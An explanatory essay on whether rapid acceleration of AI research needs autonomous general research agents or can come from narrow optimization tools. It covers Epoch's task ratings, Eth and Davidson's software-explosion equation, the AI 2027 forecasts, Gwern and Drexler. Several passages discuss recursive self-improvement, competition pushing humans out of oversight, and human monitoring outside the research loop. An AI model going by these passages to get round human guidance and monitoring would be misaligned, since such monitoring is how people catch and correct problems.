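# Whether accelerating AI research needs general agents or only narrow research tools

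## What AI research consists of, and what "narrow", "general" and "autonomous" mean

AI research and development (AI R&D) is all the work that produces better AI systems, including work on ideas, experiments, code, data, training, chips and infrastructure. AI systems now do a growing part of this work, such as writing code, tuning settings, searching for faster algorithms and monitoring long computations. Researchers disagree about what kind of AI system would be needed to speed up AI progress dramatically. Some think it would take systems that can do a researcher's whole job and design their own successors. Others expect much of the speedup to come from specialised tools that people apply to one well-specified problem at a time.

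### How a frontier model comes to be

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Most today are large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text, code and other data to predict what comes next. To develop a new one, researchers propose changes to the architecture (the arrangement of calculations inside the model), the learning algorithm or the mix of training data. Testing every idea at full size would cost far too much, so they train small models with and without each change and compare them. A gain that persists as the test models grow may still vanish at full size. Deciding which small results to trust takes what researchers call taste, the ability to judge which questions, experiments and results deserve effort before the outcome is known.

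Other teams meanwhile collect the training data, filter out junk and duplicates, and increasingly use existing models to write or grade new material. In the large training run that follows, called pre-training, thousands of chips work in parallel to adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Such runs can take three months or more (Chan, Winter and colleagues, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). Engineers monitor the run throughout because a hardware fault or a sudden rise in the model's error can waste days of expensive computation.

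After pre-training, a model can continue a text but is not yet much use as an assistant. In post-training, developers train it further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward signal strengthens the behavior that led to success. Evaluation covers ability, reliability and safety, and takes place during the earlier stages as well as at the end. The results inform expensive decisions about whether to scale up a method, retrain a model or release it.

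All of this runs on specialised chips. A kernel is a small program that carries out one basic computation, such as matrix multiplication, on these chips. A training run executes the same few kernels over and over, so making one even slightly faster saves computing time on every run that uses it. Similar engineering goes into inference, which means running a finished model for its users.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimates how much hardware, spending and algorithms have each contributed to AI progress. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5 times a year, and spending on hardware about 2.5 times a year. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. Multiplied together, these give 11.25, which the paper rounds down to a tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", meaning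 computing power adjusted for how well the algorithms use it. Each factor is uncertain, and no research tool directly supplies the money spent on hardware. The paper attributes most of the algorithmic gain to the accumulation of many incremental changes, and only a small part to breakthroughs.

Improvements in software can contribute to further research sooner than improvements in hardware. Chan and colleagues point out that a better algorithm can be used in research almost at once, while a better chip usually requires years of manufacturing and construction first.

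### Dividing the work into tasks

The stages of development leave out much of researchers' daily work. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers, whose work fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing the results, communicating, and studying other people's work. According to Owen's summary of the interviews, coding, debugging and monitoring training runs are among the easier tasks to automate, while high-level planning and interpreting results are among the harder ones. Planning took relatively little time but was crucial to a project's productivity. The share of working hours that AI takes over may therefore be a poor measure of how much it contributes to progress.

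Epoch AI, the research group that published those interviews, has since drawn up a much more detailed list of tasks in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The title refers to O\*NET, a United States database of about 1,000 occupations and their tasks. O\*NET is too coarse to describe AI research. Its nearest entry to a frontier AI researcher has tasks as vague as developing "solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch's list has over sixty tasks in six categories, which Envisioning's glossary entry on the project, *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), gives as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. "Run", for example, covers monitoring training and evaluation runs, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the service to users reliable.

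Epoch decided against sorting the tasks by stage of development, partly because a job like writing experiment code would turn up in every stage. Its researchers split a task wherever AI might automate the parts at very different times. They were especially careful with tasks that call for taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them.

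Epoch also rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing, and at 1, it is occasionally convenient. At 2, AI assists, while a person drives the work and reviews everything. At 3, it collaborates, doing large chunks of the work under close direction. At 4, it leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves the output. At 5, it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Epoch calls the ratings "quite subjective" and invites others to improve on them.

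Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* applies this scale to the company's own AI R&D. According to the summary of its results by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's Claude models led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or above. Claude was not fully autonomous in any part that Anthropic measured. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader assigned the levels. The grader was from the same model family as the AI it was assessing, which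 is a reason to treat 26% as a rough figure.

An average like that also hides variation between tasks. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the technical report on an open model for mathematics and search, gives a breakdown. Nine of the project's core contributors rated AI's autonomy in 11 kinds of work, on a five-level scale whose top level includes identifying the research objectives. Overall, they rated experimentation and deployment engineering at 4, the design of the model's architecture and of its learning algorithm at 2, and the other seven kinds of work at 3. No contributor rated either design task above 3. Nine people's opinions of their own project are weak evidence, but the pattern is close to what Owen's interviewees had expected two years earlier.

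OpenAI's figures complicate that pattern. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the company's estimates that its coding agents finish research tasks without human help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time when writing inference and serving code. Writing serving code is engineering, and it requires few of the conceptual leaps people usually have in mind when they call research hard to automate. The agents are still improving quickly. In October 2026 they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

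Task ratings have a more basic limitation, which Epoch acknowledges. Future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, and a list of human tasks would not capture that progress. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judges the existing evidence insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI R&D.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

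"Narrow AI" can mean a system that can do only a few things, or a system that has been given a narrow job. A pocket calculator is narrow in the first sense because it can only do arithmetic. An accountant who spends the day adding up columns is doing equally narrow work, but could do many other things. Much of the argument about "narrow AI" switches between these two meanings, so it helps to keep them separate.

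A system's generality is the range of tasks it can do. A task's generality depends on how much people settle beforehand. In a fixed-score task, they set the goal and the measure of success before the work begins. For example, they might ask for a kernel to run faster without changing its output. A program or test, called an evaluator, then scores each candidate solution. In open-ended research, such as finding a better way to train models, choosing the question and the measure of success is part of the task. Autonomy is how much a system decides and does without a person approving each step. Capability is how well it performs, regardless of its range of tasks or how closely people supervise it.

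| Case | Range of the system | Task it receives | Autonomy | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuner | One kind of search | Fixed score | Runs unattended, but selects only the next settings to try | Can beat manual tuning; no use for anything else |
| Evolutionary code search driven by a general language model | A general model inside a loop that needs an evaluator | Fixed score | Runs unattended; people choose the problem and the evaluator | Has found faster algorithms and better chip circuits |
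| Coding assistant | General | Anything from one line of code to a large feature | Low: a person accepts, edits or rejects each piece of work | High but uneven |
| Fully autonomous researcher | General | Open-ended | Chooses questions, runs experiments and acts on the results | Would have to match experts across the whole job; does not yet exist |

Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as how large a correction the model makes after each batch of data. A hyperparameter tuner tries many combinations and keeps the one with the best score. It may run unattended all night, so it is highly autonomous in one sense, but it decides only which settings to try next. A program that runs unattended for a long time is still not a researcher if people have already made every interesting decision. Owen classes such tools as AutoML, the full automation of well-defined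 steps in applying machine learning.

Evolutionary code search is hard to classify as narrow or general, and much of the later dispute concerns it. A general language model proposes changes to a program, an evaluator scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. This job is as narrow as the tuner's, but the model doing it may also be able to write essays, answer legal questions or plan an experiment. Here, a narrow research optimizer means a system that searches for better solutions to one specified problem, judged by a score that people fixed in advance. Both the tuner and the code search fit this definition, although only the code search uses a general model. A general research agent means an AI system that can take on most kinds of research task and choose its own steps over long stretches of work.

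Pistillo and colleagues distinguish an AI agent assigned to optimize kernels from an automated AI researcher by what each could affect. The agent makes only operational decisions, about how efficiently models run, while the automated researcher could shape how a successor model is trained and evaluated. The same model might fill both roles, with different instructions, permissions and computing budgets.

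Coding assistants show the reverse combination, a general system under close human control. The lowest level in *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation, is for systems that extend what people can do without taking over authority to carry out or validate the work. Many assistants started at that level and have since moved to higher ones. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up. OpenAI is aiming for a fuller automated researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

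### Two accounts of where the speed comes from

The first account goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. His machine's design ability is part of a general ability, and his conclusion depends on the further assumption that improvements do not become too hard to find. Chan and colleagues give a modern form of the argument that starts from skill at AI research in particular. AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which produces better AI systems, and those enlarge the workforce again. The full version is recursive self-improvement, in which an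 AI system designs and builds a more capable successor, which does the same in turn. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

On the second account, people keep choosing the problems, and many separate tools speed up the work. One finds faster kernels, another improves training data, a third helps lay out chips, and the gains feed back into the research that produces the next tools. The researcher K. Eric Drexler has argued for a model of this kind, which can be called systemic improvement because no single system improves itself. Chan and colleagues observe that better chips have long powered better chip-design tools in a similar loop. They think AI may differ because it can replace people in a growing share of research tasks, so that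 each software advance speeds up more of the process. Someone who holds the second account can accept this and still doubt that replacing people requires one general researcher. Genewein and colleagues expect the largest effect from full automation, but they also allow for partial loops, such as AI systems that curate or create training data for the next generation of models.

Which account is right affects whether a government or company should withhold general research agents while keeping everything else. If rapid progress depends on such agents, withholding them would slow AI down, which some people want and others would find unacceptable. If narrow optimizers can deliver most of the speed, withholding general agents would cause little delay, and the case for doing so would have to rest on keeping AI research understandable, so that people can explain why a system works, predict how it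 will behave and repair it when it fails. Chan and colleagues warn that as people take less part in AI R&D, they could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems. Narrow tools might prevent that by keeping people in charge of the research questions, but they might also produce many high-scoring designs that nobody can explain.

The policy would also have to specify what it withholds. A ban on general models in AI research would rule out evolutionary code search as well as the autonomous researcher. If the ban covered only unsupervised open-ended work, the code search could continue using the same general model.

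## The view that acceleration depends on autonomous general researchers

The view that general research agents would greatly speed up AI progress starts from the fact that companies can copy software cheaply. Good human researchers take many years to train, and AI companies compete for a small pool of them. If an AI system could do a researcher's whole job, a company could run as many copies as its chips allowed. The copies would then look for ways to run more copies, or better ones, on the same chips.

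Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson work through this argument in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They ask what would happen once AI systems could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. To isolate the effect of better software, they imagine the chip supply stops growing then. Software here means everything except the hardware, including architectures, training methods, data, and the surrounding programs that let a model use tools or work through a long task.

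### From one researcher to millions

Training a frontier model takes vastly more computation than running one copy of it, so when training ends, a company can use the same chips to run many copies at once. Eth and Davidson estimated in March 2025 that the chips behind a frontier training run could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. The number rises as models grow. Under a common rule for dividing training computation between model size and data, a hundred times more computation is used to train a model ten times as large on ten times as much data. Each copy then takes ten times as much computation to run, so the larger stock of chips can run ten times as many copies. Eth and Davidson expected the number to reach many millions within a few years.

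Ten million copies might do only as much work as a few thousand experts if the first such systems needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Eth and Davidson expect this gap to shrink quickly, because the efficiency of AI software has been doubling roughly every six months. That figure is midway between a doubling time of eight months for training and one of about four months for running models, and the four-month figure partly reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They guess that with so many extra researchers, efficiency might double every month or two.

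That would be a large jump in speed, but progress could slow again afterwards. Each improvement enlarges the AI workforce, but the next one is harder to find. Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* places this in a wider class of positive feedback loops, which produce accelerating growth only under certain conditions.

### How the returns to research decide the outcome

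Eth and Davidson illustrate the condition with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. Whether progress accelerates then depends on how many papers the next doubling takes.

| Doubling of efficiency | Researchers at work | Papers needed if each doubling takes 3 times as many | Time taken | Papers needed if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many | Time taken |
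|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

Research gets harder in both cases. In the first, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce, and progress fades. In the second, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. The threshold between the two is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

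Eth and Davidson express the same comparison in general terms with one number, *r*, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software doubles when the cumulative effort spent on software research doubles. They count software as doubling when the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or when the AI researchers improve enough to help research as much as doubling their number would.

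Let *S* be the level of software and *E* the cumulative research effort. By the definition of *r*, *S* grows in proportion to *E* raised to the power *r*. Once AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed, the effort added each day is proportional to *S*. Putting these two facts together gives the growth equation, in which *k* is a constant:

dS/dt = k · S^(2 − 1/r)

Dividing both sides by *S* gives the proportional growth rate, k · S^(1 − 1/r). When *r* is 1, the exponent is zero and software grows at a steady exponential rate. As software improves, the growth rate rises if *r* is above 1 and falls if *r* is below 1. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one.

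Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With *r* at 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year, which Eth and Davidson put in the same range as recent yearly progress from software and hardware combined. Even this slowing case could be eventful, because the systems would be very capable at the start. With *r* at 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Taken literally, the equation gives infinitely good software after about 81 days. But *r* would have to fall long before that, because a fixed set of chips can support only a finite level of intelligence. Nobody knows how far above the first automated researchers that limit lies.

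Researchers can estimate *r* from history by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. Eth and Davidson rely most on Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition, which gives a central value of 1.4 and a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central values for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles called satisfiability problems. Eth and Davidson then raise the estimate, perhaps doubling it for improvements made after pre-training and perhaps doubling it again for new abilities that efficiency figures miss. Their best guess is then between 1 and 4. They lower it to roughly 0.5 to 2 because past researchers had a growing supply of chips for their experiments and the AI researchers they imagine would not.

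The dividing line of 1 falls well inside that range, and Eth and Davidson accept that nobody can be confident whether the true value is above or below it. The data are also weaker than the equation suggests. Epoch used the number of published authors as a stand-in for research effort, which ignores differences in ability and ideas borrowed from other fields. Its image recognition figures measure the cost of training a system, whereas the size of the AI workforce depends on the cost of running one. The two upward adjustments are educated guesses, and without them *r* would look considerably more likely to be below 1.

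Forethought's follow-up, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, estimates about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into less than one. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, counting all sources of progress, including hardware.

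### Why the model assumes full automation

The growth equation holds only if research effort rises in proportion to software quality. This is the case when AI does all the labour. If people must still do part of it, their number does not double when software quality does, so their work increasingly limits the rate of progress.

Eth and Davidson still expect large gains before full automation. If AI took over 95% of the tasks, people could concentrate on the other 5% and give them twenty times as much attention as before. But this gain would come only once, because further improvements in software would not add more people to do the remaining tasks. After full automation, each improvement would enlarge the entire workforce. On this argument, automating the last few tasks matters far out of proportion to the working time they take.

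Automating all of AI research does not, in principle, require any one system to be general. Eth and Davidson describe a workforce of identical general intelligences, each able to do every research task, but they present this as a simplification. A collection of specialised systems that together did all the research would satisfy the same equation. The reason to doubt that anyone could build such a collection in practice is that research keeps producing small unforeseen jobs, and somebody would have to notice each one, build a tool for it and make that tool work with the others. A general agent could do that work, but if people did it, the automation would be incomplete.

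### The staged forecast of AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, turned this argument into a sequence of dated milestones. The interviewer in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) describes it as a story that forks partway through, supported by a set of numerical forecasts. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) covers the period from the full automation of coding to superintelligence.

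The forecast describes each milestone by its progress multiplier. A multiplier of 5 means that a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in five weeks without it. The forecast assumes no growth in the computing power used for training, and its dates assume that the first milestone arrives in March 2027, as it does in the story.

| Milestone | What the system can do | Multiplier | Median date (80% range) |
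|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best engineer's coding work, 30 times as fast, with 30 copies for every human researcher | 5 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for the best researcher's whole job | 25 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median | 250 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
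| Artificial superintelligence | Exceeds the best people by a similar margin at every cognitive task | 2,000 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that people working without AI help would need about 19 years to get from the second milestone to the third. Applying the multipliers shortens this to a few months.

The first two rows bear most directly on whether acceleration needs a general researcher. In the main version of the forecast, people still decide which experiments to run when the superhuman coder arrives, and they direct large teams of AI agents that carry those experiments out. The coder writes code about a hundred times faster than people do, but research as a whole goes only five times faster, because teams must still wait for experiments to finish, interpret the results and choose what to try next. On these numbers, a system that does every kind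 of coding but nothing else speeds research up fivefold, and a complete researcher, which also makes those choices, raises the speedup to 25 times.

The numbers have a weak basis, as Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge. They estimated the multiplier of 5 by listing the ways in which abundant coding labour would help. For example, concentrating the chips on one team's project at a time might speed research up by 1.5 to 3 times, and wasting fewer experiments by 1.2 to 2 times. The factors combined to 5.8, which they lowered to 5. The same method gave a multiplier of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. They thought this far too high and relied instead on surveys, which gave about 25. If the method overshoots so badly at the second milestone, it is hard to trust it much at the first.

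The surveys were also small. One asked eight current and former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster work would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best people rather than at the median. The median answer was 6.25 times. Another surveyed five current or former employees of frontier companies. The figure of 250 extrapolates from answers about differences between human researchers to systems well beyond any human, so no existing researcher's experience can confirm it.

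### What the forecasters later changed

The same group's *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, December 2025) put the expected arrival of the superhuman coder three to five years later than the old model had, at around 2032. With both models at their middle settings, the difference was five years. The group attributed about two of those years to expecting less help from AI before coding is fully automated. The old model had left out diminishing returns to software research at this stage, and a bug had exaggerated the speedup from partly automated work. Slower growth in chips and staff added roughly another year, as did counting the computing power that experiments use. The remaining year came from updated settings, mostly about how quickly AI was learning to handle longer coding tasks.

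The group also changed its account of what happens after full automation. In the new model, further acceleration comes mainly from better research taste. At the model's middle settings, better taste alone, without more chips or better coding, is not enough to sustain the acceleration, because each doubling of the research speedup takes 20% longer than the one before. An *r* of about 0.8 in Eth and Davidson's equation would produce the same slowdown, although the two models measure slightly different things. In the original forecast, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. The new model's result is very uncertain, however, and the doublings get faster in 38% of its simulations.

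The forecasts have since moved partway back toward earlier dates. The group now uses a slightly easier milestone, the Automated Coder, reached when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for it from late 2029 to mid 2028. The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that actual progress has run at roughly 70 to 90% of the pace in AI 2027.

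That update also shows how little anyone knows about the speedup from today's tools. Kokotajlo's middle estimate is that AI makes software engineers at leading companies twice as fast. An experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a gain of only 4 to 20%, though METR believed that the people who expected most from AI tended not to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff estimated a speedup of about fourfold. Kokotajlo assumes that the gain beyond normal speed doubles every five months and that the Automated Coder corresponds to engineers working twenty times as fast. If engineers are now twice as fast, the gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. With a starting speedup of 1.2, it would take almost three years.

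The group also lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when AI 2027 came out, which makes the early, human-directed part of the acceleration look weaker. It began to model the time needed to retrain a system before it can benefit from a better algorithm, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely. After these revisions, the group's forecast of a dramatic speedup depends more on full automation, though the group is less sure that full automation would produce one. The multipliers of 25 and above apply to systems that do not yet exist, so a year and a half of roughly accurate pacing provides little evidence about them.

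### Whether tools turn into agents

The arguments so far concern the size of the AI workforce, but another holds that autonomy makes a system more intelligent. It began as a reply to Holden Karnofsky, who proposed in 2011 that advanced AI could be a tool. A tool works out which action would best meet a goal and shows the answer to a person, as a route planner does, while an agent also carries out the action. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will beat tools both economically and intellectually.

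The economic argument is that people slow the process down. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the algorithm can make the whole process more than twice as fast. Gwern uses chess as an example of how the human role then tends to shrink. In games where players could consult computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the machine to check for blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the machine's suggestions. By about 2007, human involvement was increasingly a disadvantage, because players lost games through mistakes, some as simple as clicking on the wrong square.

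The intellectual argument is that learning involves a series of choices. Some data points teach a system more than others, and some problems deserve more computation. A system that can choose what to look at, how long to think and which experiment to run will therefore learn more from the same resources. In statistics, for example, researchers who analyse a trial's results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the sample a fixed plan would use. Shifting measurements towards whatever is proving hardest to estimate can improve results by 50% or more over spreading them evenly.

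Gwern adds a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always decline to act and just report its answer, so the best agent can match the best tool and may surpass it. The proof depends on the agent having enough data to learn when acting is worthwhile, and it doesn't establish how large the advantage is. Gwern acknowledges that someone could accept the proof and still think agents and tools end up equally intelligent.

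This view depends heavily on how broadly agency is defined. Gwern's list of useful actions includes tuning hyperparameters, designing experiments, and even the attention mechanism a neural network uses to focus on part of its input. Some of these require little autonomy. For example, Bayesian optimization, a standard method for tuning hyperparameters, tests a few settings and fits a statistical model that predicts the score of every untried setting and how uncertain each prediction is. It then picks the setting that best combines a high predicted score with the potential to learn something, runs that experiment, updates the model, and repeats.

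Such a program chooses its own experiments and learns from them, so it gains in the way Gwern describes, but it is still a narrow research optimizer, like any hyperparameter tuner. Gwern's statistical examples are also narrow. They are good evidence for letting a system adapt its choices as results come in, but they don't measure how much more it would gain from being able to choose the question, replace a misleading score or abandon the project for a better one. A general researcher might gain a great deal from those wider choices, but the evidence for that has to come from actual research.

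One of Gwern's own examples shows that a system can get most of the benefit of choice from a very limited choice. Compared with joining a queue at random, having each person look at two queues and take the shorter one cuts the longest waits dramatically. Letting them look at three or more adds comparatively little. Research may not work the same way, since its most valuable choices may be rare and large.

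The economic argument also applies unevenly to AI research. Waiting a day for someone to approve a three-month training run adds about 1% to the time it takes. A kernel search that tests a new candidate every few seconds can't wait for approval each time, but it doesn't need to, because people approved the scoring method in advance. In fast, repetitive work, competition therefore mainly rewards narrow tools that run unattended. It would favour general agents once they could make the slower decisions between searches as well as people do, or nearly as well and far more cheaply. Gwern expects companies to prefer agents unless they are considerably worse, although regulation and fear of rare disasters may delay the switch. If that is right, it explains why companies would adopt general agents, but it doesn't show that acceleration depends on them, because a company may choose the cheaper way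 of doing research even when others would have led to the same discoveries.

### When improvement becomes self-sustaining

A 2026 model separates the question of whether AI progress feeds on itself from the question of how autonomous the AI is. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats the whole process of AI development as the thing that improves, including the people, chips and tests. He looks for the point at which a small gain in AI's research ability leads to a larger gain in the next generation of systems. The idea resembles the reproduction number of a disease, which shows whether each infection leads to more than one other. Burtsev's version is

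R = χ · a / σ

Here *a* measures how strongly better AI would raise the productivity of later research if nothing limited the effect. χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit, between 0 and 1, that remains after testing, review and integration into the next system. σ (sigma) is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next when R is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1.

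With invented values of 3 for *a* and 2 for σ, a process that passes on half of the potential benefit has an R of 0.75. If better testing and faster review raise the fraction to 0.8, R rises to 1.2 and progress becomes self-reinforcing, even with the same AI model. Burtsev stresses that χ is a property of the development process. It can be high in a laboratory where people check and integrate AI's work efficiently, and low for a highly autonomous system if most of its results fail their tests or never reach the next model.

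Eth and Davidson's equation is a special case of Burtsev's model. R equals their *r* when AI does all the research, the whole benefit reaches the next generation of systems, and there is no delay between cycles. When only part of the benefit gets through, acceleration requires a higher *r*. With an *r* of 1.4, their central figure for image recognition, at least 71% of the benefit would have to get through. Full automation might be the easiest way to achieve that, but it is one of several in the model.

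The model also distinguishes fast progress from self-sustaining progress. More money, chips or researchers speed everything up, but in the basic version they leave R unchanged. A field can therefore advance very quickly while R stays below 1, or R can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. The length of a development cycle also limits how fast gains compound, because a small gain can grow by at most a factor of R per cycle. If R were 1.2 and each cycle took six months, an initial advantage would grow by no more than 44% a year. Good ideas within one approach to AI may also run out, which would raise σ and eventually bring R back below 1.

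The mathematics follows from its assumptions, but it describes small changes around an existing course of progress. Burtsev presents his numerical scenarios as illustrations, and nobody has yet measured *a* or χ at a real AI company. That would require tracing how much an improvement in one system speeds up development of the next, which is much harder than plotting benchmark scores over time.

Burtsev then extends the model to several organisations that learn from one another. If two laboratories each have an R of 0.7, neither could sustain acceleration alone. But if each also gains from the other's improvements with a strength of 0.4, through published papers, shared tools or people changing jobs, their combined R is 1.1, which is enough to sustain acceleration together.

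## The view that tools and services are enough

AI systems can benefit from one another's advances, much as Burtsev's two laboratories do. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) bases its model of systemic improvement on this idea.

Most studies of superintelligence at the time pictured a single general agent, which might rewrite itself until it far surpassed people. Drexler instead proposed "comprehensive AI services", where a service is a task that a system performs for a client, either a person or another program. Translating a document and searching for a better network design are both services. Developing a new service on request is also a service, and the model depends on it. A collection of systems that can build whatever system a client needs is as capable as a general intelligence, although no single system in it has to be general. Drexler equates the "comprehensive" in the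 model's name with the "general" in "artificial general intelligence". The dispute is therefore about whether one agent must have this general ability or many systems can supply it together.

### From separate tasks to recursive improvement

The core argument starts from Drexler's assumption that advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all human tasks, a little at a time. Any part of AI R&D that AI does not yet do is a human task, so people will be able to automate and speed up all of AI R&D in the same way. Since AI R&D produces better AI, each gain helps bring about the next.

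Drexler calls the process "asymptotically" recursive, meaning that it gets ever closer to complete automation. As it does, each hour of human effort yields more progress, with no obvious upper limit. The argument therefore does not depend on automation ever being complete.

The examples available in 2019 were modest. Researchers had programs that tuned hyperparameters, discovered better rules for adjusting a network's parameters during training, and designed the building blocks of networks. People still had to define each program's search space, the range of candidates it could test. A program that assembles networks from a menu of twelve operations may find an excellent combination of them, but it cannot add a new operation to the menu.

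Drexler concedes that defining new search spaces and making fundamental innovations in architectures and training methods would depend on human insight "for some time to come". The early gains would come from automated search, which could take a person's idea, test it, tune it and combine it with existing components much faster than people could. Drexler cites a remark by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that several slightly new ideas can have a big effect if they work well together. That fits the estimate by Genewein and colleagues that most algorithmic progress comes from many incremental changes.

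The three steps are valid, but the conclusion depends mostly on the opening assumption. Choosing research questions is a human task too, so someone who doubts that AI will learn to do it well can reject that assumption. Drexler considers it a strength that the model needs no assumptions about the pace or order of automation, but this also means nobody can use it to work out whether half-automated research would run twice as fast or ten times as fast.

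The three steps also don't rule out a general researcher, because a single agent that took over one task after another would fit them just as well. The case against needing such an agent depends on how AI R&D tasks relate to one another.

### Why agents would be products of development

Drexler argues that developing a training algorithm, building a benchmark, searching for architectures and designing a chip are only loosely connected tasks, and that none of them requires competence at everything. AI developers might one day produce a general agent that transforms itself, and it could be a dangerous product, but they do not need one as part of the development process.

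Drexler argues that a single self-improving system would have to do all the same work as a large network of tools, even though it may sound simpler. It would have to propose, build, train and test new designs, as a research organisation does, and also combine all these abilities in one autonomous agent. The agent would also need to be very good at AI development before it could redesign itself into something superhuman. Its developers could apply that skill to their ordinary research first, so the acceleration would begin before any self-improving agent existed.

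A fleet of self-driving cars can improve without any car modifying itself. The cars send their experience to a development centre, which can draw on millions of miles of driving a day. The centre trains and tests a new version, and every car downloads it. Drexler expects AI research to work in a similar way. A system that builds AI systems is itself a product of R&D, and some of the systems it builds will be better at building AI. This process can be recursive without any system in it altering itself or pursuing goals in the outside world.

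A service can combine a narrow job with broad knowledge. A translation system would benefit from knowing a great deal about chemistry, history and psychology, because texts deal with all of these, but its job would still end once it had translated the text. Drexler argues that a system optimized for both quality and efficiency would spend its computation only on translating. By this definition, evolutionary code search counts as a service even when a general language model drives it.

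The timing argument is persuasive about how an acceleration could start, but weaker on what happens later, because a self-improving agent might overtake the network of services once both existed. In the 2019 report, Drexler expects that someone will build such an agent unless others actively prevent it, and that advanced services would make it easier to build. He also finds "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. A government that withheld general agents would therefore have to enforce an unclear restriction that became steadily easier to break.

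### Keeping people outside the inner loop

If human involvement slows research down, as Gwern argues, competition might push people out of AI R&D and remove a safeguard. Drexler answers that only some kinds of involvement cause delay. Participation means doing part of the work inside the research cycle, which has to wait for people to finish. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results, for example by checking how well new components perform in applications. Monitoring means watching the flow of information, the use of resources and the abilities of finished components, so that people can step in if something looks dangerous. Guidance and monitoring can take place outside the cycle, so a company could stop participating in the fastest part of its research without giving up either. For example, a researcher could review the week's best learning algorithms, adjust the objective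 and look into any unexplained use of computing power while hardly delaying a system that tested thousands of algorithms a day.

Drexler limits this claim to basic research, which produces algorithms, training methods and components for further research. These products need not affect the outside world directly, but applications usually do. Developing applications often takes many rounds of human feedback. That feedback is part of making something people want, and it happens outside the research loop that determines how fast the technology advances.

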